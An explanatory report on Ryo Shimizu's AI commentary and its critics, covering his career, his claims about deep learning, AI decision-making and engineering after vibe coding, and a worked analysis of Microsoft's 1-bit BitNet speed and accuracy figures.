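# Criticism of Ryo Shimizu's AI Commentary and His Replies

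## Who Ryo Shimizu is and what he has said about AI

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, company founder and author who writes online as shi3z. He founded the software company UEI in 2003 and co-founded the AI company Ghelia in 2017, and his books explain programming and artificial intelligence to general readers. Assessing any criticism of his AI commentary requires knowing what he said, when and how firmly he said it, and whether it was a forecast, a factual report or an opinion. Later events can confirm or refute a forecast. To check a report that someone built a program with AI, readers need the program itself or enough detail to repeat the attempt. Opinions about what engineers ought to value can be debated, but experiments can't settle them.

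### Career

Shimizu comes from Nagaoka, in Niigata Prefecture, and studied at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. As a student, he worked on the operating system for a Microsoft game console. In 1998 he joined Dwango, a Japanese internet company, and was vice president of its North American arm until he left to start UEI.

He described the move from UEI to Ghelia in *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* (roughly, "We will build the age in which every industry turns to AI"), an interview by the writer Ryotaro Washio (鷲尾) from October 2020 or later. Shimizu said that he had run UEI on instinct for some 14 years and found he could not manage an organisation of more than 20 people. The company had by then grown to around 130. He decided to make something simply because he wanted to, hoping it might also bring in contract work. The result was enchantMOON, a tablet for handwritten input. Several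 companies then proposed working together, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories, a Sony group research company.

UEI and the Sony laboratory set up Ghelia as a joint venture in June 2017. At the time of the interview, Shimizu was its president and chief executive, and also a visiting researcher in the Rekimoto laboratory at the University of Tokyo. His books include *Yoku wakaru jinkō chinō* ("Understanding AI") and an introduction to programming as part of a general education.

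Ghelia sells AI systems to other businesses. For the Try Group, which runs a home-tutoring service, it helped build a roughly ten-minute test that identifies a pupil's weak topics, and a system that picks practice questions for the pupil's entrance exam. Tens of thousands of pupils sat a test to supply the data. As Ghelia's founder and chief executive, Shimizu had a commercial interest in companies adopting AI. The interview appeared on the website of Globis Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that had invested in Ghelia in April 2020.

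### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, including program code. The Keio University researcher Satoshi Kurihara (栗原) credits LLMs with AI's return to wide attention since 2020. His *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social change brought by the coexistence of people and AI") also describes a shift from AI as a tool towards "autonomous general-purpose AI", which has a purpose, understands its situation and chooses its own actions without detailed instructions.

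That is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but not the same. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. A system could choose its own actions and still do many tasks worse than a person.

"Singularity" is an even looser term. Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University explained it to Japanese computing professionals in *編集にあたって* ("From the editor"), his January 2015 introduction to a magazine feature on whether the singularity was 30 years away (塚本, 2015). He described two steps. First, computers, or people whose abilities computers have enhanced, become more intelligent than humans have ever been. Then that intelligence takes over the advancement of science and technology, and the curve of progress bends sharply upwards at the point called the singularity. Tsukamoto treated the second step as inevitable once the first had happened,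 and noted that guesses about when the first would happen ranged from 50 years to 100 years to never.

By 2026 some industry leaders were using "singularity" for something already under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, and quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". This definition requires much less than Tsukamoto's. AI that helps to build better AI would meet it, even if AI had not yet solved any great scientific problem. A critic and a commentator can therefore agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether the singularity is near.

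Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code it writes, with little or no manual coding. McHugh-Johnson (2025), in *Ask a Techspert*, an explainer on Google's company blog, presented it as a way for almost anyone to make websites and apps. Experienced programmers have tried to keep the term narrower. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, argued soon after the term appeared that much AI-assisted programming is not vibe coding. By May 2026 the line had blurred in his own work. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, called this realisation disturbing. ("Agentic engineering" is the professional's version, in which a programmer directs AI agents that write and run code.)

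### Deep learning and Japan, 2017

In April 2017 the website Nippon.com published Shimizu's article *Deep Learning’s Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, a translation of a Japanese text dated 30 March. Shimizu argued that Japan had come late to AI in general and was now missing out on its most productive branch, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data.

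Shimizu divided the history of AI into three generations of his own devising. The first covered Alan Turing's broad ideas about machine intelligence, including neural networks. The second was signal and information processing, where he placed more than 90% of AI researchers. He credited this field with the World Wide Web and Google's search engine, which is a very broad use of the term AI. The third was deep learning, which he said became practical only when computers grew powerful enough. He wrote that experts were scarce everywhere because few people had worked on machine learning in the 1990s. In Japan, he said, almost no university or research organisation employed a dedicated deep learning researcher, and many of the professors leading new programmes were little better than novices.

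Shimizu relied on his own experience to describe the attitude of Japanese academics. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had asked him to help plan two sessions on deep learning for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's symposium in June 2016. While the planners discussed titles, one academic said that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its name. This single remark is weak evidence about a whole profession, though Shimizu added as context that deep learning made up only a small part of that symposium's programme and that the meeting took place before Google released its neural translation system in November 2016.

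Translation was his main example. Japanese researchers had put most of their effort into analysing the structure of language, because they believed they could understand intelligence logically and then rebuild it. Google's system skipped that analysis and learned to translate from countless examples, and its translations improved sharply. Shimizu saw the same pattern in go. Earlier programmers had given their systems rules and tactics, but none of those systems could match the leading players. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of past games, used one neural network to evaluate positions and another to guide its moves. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

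The article comes closest to a forecast when it discusses this change of method. Shimizu wrote that Japanese researchers had to accept that Google's approach might be the way forward, or risk continuing down "a dead-end road". He gave no date for this prediction and hedged half of it. He was much firmer about the state of Japanese universities in 2017, a claim that staff lists and publication records could test.

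### AI as a decision-maker, about 2020

Shimizu again used go as his main example when Washio asked him how far businesses had got with AI. He compared the moment to the early internet he remembered from entering university in 1994, when new companies were rushing in and many people doubted that much would change. He was certain that AI could change the world greatly because it could make decisions in a person's place, sometimes more accurately than the person. He said people at AI conferences around the world were most astonished by AI winning at go, and less impressed by it telling dogs from cats in pictures. To win at go, a system has to analyse a position, judge it and form a strategy.

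He then applied the argument to management. He said an AI could read a profit-and-loss statement and a balance sheet and make a business decision, and that with enough data it would decide more accurately than a human. He presented this as something AI could already do, but did not compare an AI system with actual managers.

The weak point in the argument is the step from go to management. In go, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and each game ends with a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from the results. Managers cannot tell from a company's accounts most of what its competitors and customers are about to do, and they cannot rerun a year to see whether another decision would have been better. AlphaGo's victory makes it more plausible that machines can exercise judgement in general, but it does not show that one could run a company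 better than its managers.

Shimizu was more cautious about his own products. He wanted to put Ghelia's earnings from business customers into services for the public, and described two directions: a free service that anyone could use, like Google, and an expensive one for fewer users, like Photoshop. Ghelia had already been working on the second kind, but he said it was not yet easy enough for people without knowledge of AI. He had planned a launch for early the following year, the only dated forecast in the interview, but had withdrawn it because of the pandemic.

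Neither the 2017 article nor this interview mentions AGI or the singularity. In 2020 Shimizu claimed that AI can outdo people at certain kinds of decision, which is compatible with AGI being decades away. A critic who calls him overconfident about the singularity must therefore be relying on something else he wrote, and to be fair would need to give that text's date and explain what he meant by "singularity".

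### Programming after vibe coding, 2026

In October 2026 the Japanese developer site DeveloperZine, part of CodeZine, ran a two-part article based on Shimizu's interview with the AI news site AIdiver. The first part was titled *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質* ("General culture is a technique for reducing tokens: Ryo Shimizu on the qualities of an engineer in the age of AI"). Its editors date the term "vibe coding" to February 2025 and write that, in the roughly year and a half since, AI had advanced past prototypes and could write even a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes.

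The spreadsheet claim is the easiest of these to test, if the details are known, because it reports something AI can do. The editors' introduction does not attribute the clone to Shimizu or anyone else, and it does not name the AI model or list the functions that worked. Those details matter because "clone" could mean a simple grid that adds up columns or a large program that opens other people's files, recalculates thousands of linked formulas correctly and holds up in daily use. Building the large program in 30 minutes would be a much greater achievement.

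The headline about tokens is an opinion, but it has a practical side because companies that sell access to LLMs commonly charge by the token, so a long exchange costs more than a short one. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that an LLM reads and writes. The Japanese word *kyōyō*, translated here as "general culture", means the broad knowledge of an educated person and also appears in the title of Shimizu's introduction to programming. One plausible reading of the headline is that people who know the right name for what they want can ask for it briefly. For example, someone who doesn't know what double-entry bookkeeping is must describe it at length and then correct the result, instead of requesting it in a few words. This version of the idea could be tested by giving the same task to people with different backgrounds and counting the tokens each of them uses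 to reach a working program.

The second part, DeveloperZine's *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* ("The engineer the AI age needs is someone who can think of something for somebody else"), discusses what is left for engineers as they spend more time waiting for an AI to finish writing code. Shimizu's answer was "being human" rather than skill at implementation. Since writing programs no longer made up most of an engineer's role, he located an engineer's value in psychology, general culture and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is watching.

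This is mostly opinion, but it includes a forecast about the labour market. If he is right, employers should come to pay less for skill at writing code and more for the ability to understand what other people need. The article's introduction gives no date or number for that change, which makes the forecast hard to refute. His emphasis has also shifted since 2020, when he stressed that machines could take over decisions that people had always made. Six years later he said that people would still contribute concern for somebody else, and he did not claim that they would have better judgement. The two positions are compatible, because a machine that decides well still needs someone to want something on another person's behalf.

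### Hatena Bookmark

Japanese readers often discuss articles of this kind on Hatena Bookmark, where users save web pages and attach short public comments. All the comments on an article appear on one page, with featured comments at the top. The format favours quick reactions, since a comment has little room for a quotation or a calculation. Other users can give stars to comments they like, whether for accuracy or wit.

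## What critics have written and how Shimizu has answered

Searches in December 2026 found no public exchange between Shimizu and a critic of his AI commentary. The searches targeted Hatena Bookmark comment pages, blog posts, X threads and collections on Togetter, a Japanese site where users gather X posts on one page. They were far from exhaustive, so such exchanges may well exist. For now, this report has no dated source for the charges that he spreads hype and is overconfident about the singularity. Shimizu may also have replied to critics somewhere the searches didn't reach.

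Limited, indirect evidence comes from the Japanese reaction to a research result that Shimizu tested himself in 2024 and from a Hatena Bookmark thread about another writer's AI article.

### The 1-bit language model, 2024

In late February 2024, Japanese X users were discussing a Microsoft result on "1-bit" LLMs. An LLM stores what it has learned in a very large number of values called weights, and running it normally means multiplying by them repeatedly. The Microsoft team restricted each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so the computer can replace these multiplications with additions and subtractions, skipping the zeros. The name BitNet b1.58 comes from the information in a choice among three values, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

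The blogger kaeken (2024) summarised the news on 6 March in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs by Microsoft まとめ*. The summary reports 8.9 times the throughput of a conventional model with 70 billion weights, and suggests that computing might move from GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to hardware designed for addition. It opens with the title of an article, "The Impact of 1-Bit LLM", but names no author, so it is not evidence that Shimizu made these claims.

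Shimizu's name appears further down, under the heading "verification". There kaeken linked to a shi3z post titled, in rough translation, "Trying the astonishing 1-bit LLM: can it really learn?" and to a model in the shi3z account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The title is enthusiastic but includes a sceptical question, which Shimizu set out to answer by experiment. Sharing the model also let other people examine it.

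The experiment was probably small. The model's name, BitNetWikipedia110M, suggests about 110 million weights and training on Wikipedia text. The 70-billion-weight model in the speed claim would then be more than 600 times larger. A successful run at the smaller size would show that a network with such crude weights can learn, but not whether a large one matches a conventional model in accuracy or runs 8.9 times as fast.

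The searches found no other demonstration by Shimizu, and nothing connects this one to a particular critic. It shows that he once tested a striking claim, which is weaker evidence than a test run in answer to an objection. The searches also found no case of him correcting a text after a complaint, giving a critic further evidence, disputing a critic's competence or objecting to Hatena Bookmark itself.

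Other people had doubts about the same research. Scrapbox's *BitNet* (2024), a page of notes dated 28 February, collects several reactions from X:

- One user recalled a much older paper on binarised neural networks and complained that the new work did not cite it.
- Another worked out that BitNet b1.58 was a variant of an earlier BitNet, with zero added to the permitted weights.
- The same user looked at the published code and diagram, thought the design was otherwise the same as a standard Transformer (the usual architecture of an LLM), and wondered why accuracy should improve.

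The writer of another note on the page accepts the explanation for the extra speed but finds the reported accuracy gain so surprising that they decide to wait and see. None of these commenters mentions Shimizu. They were questioning Microsoft's paper, and could have put the same questions to anyone who passed on its results. If similar comments exist under something Shimizu wrote about BitNet, they would not by themselves show distrust of him.

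Readers' notes can also contain errors. The writer who decided to wait described the weights as "0 or 1 only", which fits neither version of BitNet, since the original used −1 and 1. kaeken described the three-value model but linked to the October 2023 paper on the earlier version. The code sample in that summary subtracts the average weight from each weight and keeps only the sign of the result. The result is zero only when a weight exactly equals the average, so in practice the code gives two values. Someone using either page to correct Shimizu could have introduced a new mistake.

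### Which objections could be checked

Critics of a commentator like Shimizu can allege a technical error, an overconfident forecast or a generalisation from personal experience, or they can question the commentator's trustworthiness. Each kind of objection needs different evidence. Without a text by a critic, nobody can say which is most common in his case.

Technical objections are the simplest to check. For example, a reader can settle the complaint about BitNet's missing citation by looking through the paper's references. A critic can check some accusations of hype the same way, by comparing Shimizu's description of a result with the researchers' own. The critic needs Shimizu's exact words and the date he published them, because a later revision of the paper can make a claim that was fair at the time look careless.

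Overconfidence is harder to establish, even when a forecast has a date and clearly defined terms. One failed forecast proves little unless Shimizu presented it as practically certain, since someone who gives events a 70% chance should be wrong three times in ten. Otherwise, a critic would need a series of forecasts that came true less often than he had suggested. Quoting an excited sentence about the future may support a complaint about his tone, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

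Shimizu claimed that Japanese academics neglected deep learning, and illustrated this with one academic's remark. To test the claim, a critic would have to count deep learning papers and sessions at Japanese conferences over several years.

Distrust of Shimizu himself combines a fact, his commercial interest in AI, with a judgement that this interest has distorted his commentary. To support that judgement, a critic would need to find places where he exaggerated in ways that suited his company. Without such examples, the objection remains a judgement about him as a person. It also doesn't show that any of his individual claims are wrong, since someone with a commercial interest can still describe a paper correctly.

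### A Hatena thread about another writer

In November 2026, Hatena Bookmark users discussed an article by the blogger kei_1010, who asked why AI can solve extremely hard problems yet is "pretty garbage" in ordinary workplaces. In the saved copy, the thread had 404 bookmarks and 89 comments.

The page's description features four comments on the article. One commenter joked that even if Anthropic's Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, "my Claude" had not, and concluded that the fault lay with the user. Another made a similar point, that clever subordinates will still produce poor work under an incompetent manager. A third was angrier and complained that AI was filling the internet with rubbish. The last suspected that AI had written the article.

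None of the four comments disputes that AI can solve very hard problems. Two blame the people using it, one objects to its effect on the internet, and one questions who wrote the article. The last is the most relevant to Shimizu because in it a Hatena user dismisses a different AI writer without addressing the argument. A similar remark about Shimizu would not show that readers distrust him more than they distrust other AI writers.

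Four featured comments are far too few to measure how sceptical Hatena users are in general. A fairer test would compare comments on articles by Shimizu and by other writers about the same result, published in the same week. Someone who didn't know which article each comment came from would classify them. BitNet would suit this well if enough of the discussion from February and March 2024 survives. If readers raised the same technical doubts under every article but questioned only Shimizu's honesty or competence, that would be evidence of distrust of him in particular.

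The day after publishing the article, kei_1010 also commented in the thread, and the page pins that comment above the others. The comment restates the article's argument that workplaces need to turn vague tasks into puzzles with clear rules and tests, and that people will still have to decide what counts as a correct answer. It doesn't address the suspicion that AI wrote the text. Because authors can reply on Hatena Bookmark, a search for Shimizu's replies should include its comment pages as well as his blog posts and X account.

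Comments in any thread about Shimizu may also be unrepresentative because commenters choose themselves. In this case, 89 users commented, about 22% of those who bookmarked the article. The other 315 may have agreed, disagreed or saved it for later. Many commenters use pseudonyms, so it is hard to tell whether a technical objection comes from a specialist or whether the writer has a personal stake. Stars can also move a funny comment above an accurate but dull correction.

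The page can also change, because Hatena Bookmark lets an article's owner hide comments and lets any user edit the title displayed above them. People delete posts on X, and a collection on Togetter or Scrapbox preserves only what its compiler chose to include. A criticism of Shimizu is usable as evidence only if there is a dated copy that includes the passage being criticized and any reply he made.

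## How his claims compare with research papers and later results

The 1-bit language model that Shimizu tried in early 2024 is the easiest of his subjects to check, because Microsoft's researchers published their measurements and later released a model of the same kind. Searches found no dated text in which Shimizu himself repeats the 8.9-fold speed gain or predicts the end of GPUs, so any exaggeration in kaeken's summary can't be attributed to him. Microsoft had not yet released BitNet b1.58 when kaeken wrote, so training a small version, as Shimizu did, was one of the few ways to test the idea.

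### Arithmetic with three weight values

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple rule for turning ordinary weights into −1, 0 or 1. The rule divides every weight in a table by γ, the average of the weights' absolute values, and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. Anything above 1 then becomes 1, and anything below −1 becomes −1.

For example, the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −1.3 have an average absolute value, γ, of 0.7. Dividing them by γ gives about 1.29, −0.29, 0.57 and −1.86. Rounding these to whole numbers and limiting them to the range from −1 to 1 gives 1, 0, 1 and −1. If the inputs are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the computer adds 5 and 2, skips the 3 and subtracts 1, which makes 6. Multiplying once by γ at the end gives 4.2, compared with 3.4 from the original weights. Errors of that size would damage a finished model, so Ma and colleagues trained theirs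 from scratch under the restriction, letting the other weights adjust.

kaeken's summary goes too far on this point, with the statement that addition alone now suffices for all of a model's calculations. Ma and colleagues claimed only that matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work, needs "almost no multiplication operations". Malekar, Elbtity and Zand (2024), in *MatMul or No MatMul in the Era of 1-bit LLMs*, pointed out a further limit. The method changes a model's projection layers, which hold the big tables of weights, but leaves alone the attention heads, which relate each token to the others in the text.

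Malekar and colleagues therefore adapted Amdahl's law, a standard formula for the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if projection layers take 80% of the time and become ten times faster, the whole model runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the projections took no time at all, the model would run only 5 times faster.

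Ma and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. BitNet produced each token 1.23 times as fast as a conventional model at 700 million weights, 2.71 times as fast at 3 billion and 4.1 times as fast at 70 billion. The researchers attributed the rise to larger models spending a greater share of their time in the layers BitNet changes. The largest gain they report, a 71.4-fold energy saving, covers only the arithmetic of matrix multiplication, and they estimated it from a model of chip energy use.

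### What "8.9 times" measures

Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all its users. Latency, as Ma and colleagues measured it, is the time the system takes to produce each token. A system that serves many users at once can have higher throughput than one that serves few, even if each user waits longer for each token.

The 8.9 is a throughput figure. On two Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, BitNet at 70 billion weights produced 2,977 tokens per second and the conventional model produced 333. Dividing one by the other gives 8.9. However, BitNet was working on 176 texts at once and the conventional model on 16. If each system shared its output evenly, the speed for a single text was:

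- BitNet: 2,977 / 176 ≈ 17 tokens per second
- Conventional model: 333 / 16 ≈ 21 tokens per second

In this test, each text came out about 19% more slowly with BitNet. A 400-token reply would have taken about 24 seconds instead of 19. The 8.9-fold gain came entirely from processing 11 times as many texts at once, which lets a company spread the cost of its chips over more customers but doesn't give any of them a faster answer.

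The 4.1-fold improvement in latency comes from a separate test. The two results are compatible if that test used smaller batches, since a lightly loaded system can devote more of its computing capacity to each text. The latency figure is the relevant one for a person using the model alone.

Memory explains most of the difference in batch size. Seventy billion weights at the usual 16 bits each fill about 140 of the 160 gigabytes on the two cards. The remaining 20 must hold the cached data for every text in progress. At 2 bits per weight, roughly what BitNet needs in practice, the weights fill only 17.5 gigabytes and leave about 142 free. BitNet also uses 8 bits instead of 16 for intermediate values, which may account for some of the remaining difference in batch size.

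The comparison is weaker because Ma and colleagues did not test BitNet against a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Many companies were already compressing finished models this way by 2024, as Ma and colleagues acknowledged. By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits would fill about 35 gigabytes and leave 125 free, not far short of BitNet's 142. BitNet's throughput gain over such a model would probably have been much smaller than 8.9 times, though the compressed model might have lost some accuracy. kaeken's summary describes the advance as a move from 8-bit or 4-bit models to 1-bit, which could lead a reader to think that the 8.9-fold gain was measured against those models.

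The summary gives the correct number and, in one bullet point, correctly labels it as throughput. But its opening title uses the phrase "speed increase", which most readers would take to mean a faster answer. A critic could fairly call that title misleading without disputing any figure in the paper.

### Whether the small weights cost accuracy

Ma and colleagues ran the 70-billion-weight model only to measure its use of computing resources. To measure quality, they trained much smaller models, both BitNet and conventional, on the same 100 billion tokens of text and compared them at equal sizes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven sets of questions.

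| Weights | Perplexity, conventional | Perplexity, BitNet | Accuracy, conventional | Accuracy, BitNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 12.33 | 12.87 | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.25 | 11.29 | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| 3 billion | 10.04 | 9.91 | 49.7% | 50.2% |

BitNet performs worse than a conventional model at small sizes and matches it at about 3 billion weights. The largest model tested for quality had 3.9 billion weights, about an eighteenth of the size of the model that produced the 8.9 speed figure. It was reasonable to expect the trend to continue, but the February 2024 paper did not show whether a 70-billion-weight BitNet would write as well as a conventional model. A summary that puts the 8.9 next to "without sacrificing accuracy", as kaeken's nearly does, combines a speed from one size with a quality result from another.

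The model in Shimizu's own experiment apparently had 110 million weights, less than a sixth of the smallest size in the table. Since BitNet did worst at the smallest sizes, a disappointing result from him would not have refuted Microsoft's claims.

Some of the Japanese doubts collected on Scrapbox can now be settled too. The X user who complained that the paper ignored earlier work on binarised neural networks was right, as its references omit the older paper. The complaint about credit is fair, but the omission doesn't affect the measurements. Others were astonished that accuracy improved. At 3 billion weights it rose by half a percentage point, and the paper gives no margin of error, so it is safer to call the two models equal. Ma and colleagues thought the added zero helped by letting a model ignore some of its inputs.

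They also trained a 3-billion-weight BitNet on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text. It averaged 74.3% on five benchmarks, against 73.2% for StableLM-3B, an open model trained on the same number of tokens. This makes it less likely that BitNet only keeps up when training is short. The StableLM scores came from its developers' own report, so small differences in testing could explain some of the gap.

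### Whether GPUs became unnecessary

kaeken's summary was cautious about hardware, using the verb "suggests". Ma and colleagues had called for chips designed for 1-bit models and predicted that such models would suit CPUs, the general-purpose processors in laptops and phones. Repeating the idea in March 2024 with a "might" fairly represented the researchers' ambition, although they had measured speed on GPUs.

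The prediction about CPUs held up well. In October 2024, *1-bit AI Infra* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) introduced bitnet.cpp, software for running BitNet b1.58 models on CPUs with no loss of accuracy from the conversion. The developers reported speed gains of 1.37 to 5.07 times on ARM processors, the type found in phones, and 2.37 to 6.17 times on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, with energy use falling by 55% to 82% (The Decoder, *Microsoft releases framework for highly efficient 1-bit language models*, 2024). These figures compare software on the same kind of processor, so they don't show a CPU overtaking a GPU.

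In 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. Microsoft says it performs on par with leading open full-precision models of similar size. The benchmark table in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft researchers build 1-bit AI LLM with 2B parameters* broadly supports this. BitNet averaged 54.2, slightly below Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B at 55.2. It scored lower on a mathematics test (43.4 against 53.0) and higher on following instructions (53.5 against 50.1).

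BitNet's advantage was in memory use and speed. It needed 0.4 gigabytes of memory where Qwen needed 2.6, and on a laptop it produced about 34.5 tokens per second against Qwen's 15.4. When testers compressed Qwen to 4 bits, its average score fell to 52.2, below BitNet's. The 2024 paper lacked such a comparison with a compressed model, although this one used far smaller models and measured accuracy instead of throughput.

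Tom's Hardware reported that the savings appear only when the model runs in bitnet.cpp, which was written for these weights. A developer casually trying the model with the standard Transformers library would have gotten the small weights without the speed, and could easily have concluded that the speed claims were false.

By 2025, a person could run a small and fairly capable language model on a laptop without a GPU. That makes the cautious version of the claim right for small models, but it does not support the broad version. Microsoft's model has one thirty-fifth as many weights as the model in the throughput test, and the company released code for running it on GPUs as well as CPUs. The savings Ma and colleagues measured were also for running a finished model, and training a large one still takes many GPUs or similar chips. A claim in 2024 that GPUs were finished would have been wrong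 about the industry as of December 2026.

### Programming

Shimizu's 2026 statements about engineers are harder to test by measurement. DeveloperZine reports his view that, as AI writes the code, what remains for engineers is "being human". Amdahl's law can show roughly how much of this follows from faster coding alone.

A project might take 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, checking it and getting it into use. If AI makes writing the code ten times faster, those 40 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 days, so the team delivers only about 1.6 times faster. The other work then fills 94% of the schedule, up from 60%.

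This supports half of what Shimizu said. As code becomes easier to produce, how quickly a team can deliver something useful depends more on other abilities, and the ability to notice what another person needs is plausibly one of them. But much of the remaining work is technical. Kindness won't reveal whether the program loses data when two people save at once, or whether a stranger can read the customer list. An engineer who understands how software fails may become more valuable as AI produces more code to check, unless AI takes over the checking as well.

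The editors' example of a spreadsheet clone written in 30 minutes has the same gap, because DeveloperZine gives the time for writing the program but not for making its results trustworthy. To test Shimizu's view properly, researchers would have to follow teams from the first request to a product in use and record which skills went with better products. Counting lines of code would not be enough, because the count would rise even if nobody wanted the software.

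### Forecasts and the singularity

The searches found no dated forecast of the singularity or AGI by Shimizu, so nobody can yet compare his timing with events or with other people's forecasts. They did find two dated predictions on other subjects. In 2020 he planned to launch a product early the next year, but the plan failed because of the pandemic, so it isn't evidence about his judgement of AI. In 2017 he predicted that Google's approach to translation might prove the way forward, and it did. The leading translation systems and chatbots are neural networks that learned from vast amounts of text, without hand-written rules of grammar.

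He wrote "might", and the outcome would have supported a stronger claim. A writer who had made that stronger claim would look even better in hindsight, so a correct forecast doesn't show whether the writer was overconfident.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to separate luck from judgement. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If the evidence in 2023 justified a 60% chance of some advance by 2026, one commentator might have said 60% and another 99%. If the advance arrives, the first scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the second scores (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001, so the second seems a far better forecaster even though the evidence justified only 60%.

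If both commentators make a hundred such forecasts, each with a true chance of 60%, about 60 will come true and 40 will fail. The cautious commentator averages 0.24. The bold one scores almost perfectly on the 60 successes but gets 0.98 on every failure, for an average of 0.39. The bold commentator was too confident in every forecast, including those that came true.

A reader comparing Shimizu's and his critics' claims with later results would have to consider what each side could have known at the time. If Shimizu had called something certain on thin evidence in, say, 2023, AI's rapid progress in 2026 would not clear him of overconfidence. Nor would it vindicate his critics if they had told readers that the same advance was decades away.

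Whether a forecast proves correct could also depend on how its terms are defined. A forecast of "the singularity by 2026" might be correct under the loose industry definition but wrong under Tsukamoto's stricter one.
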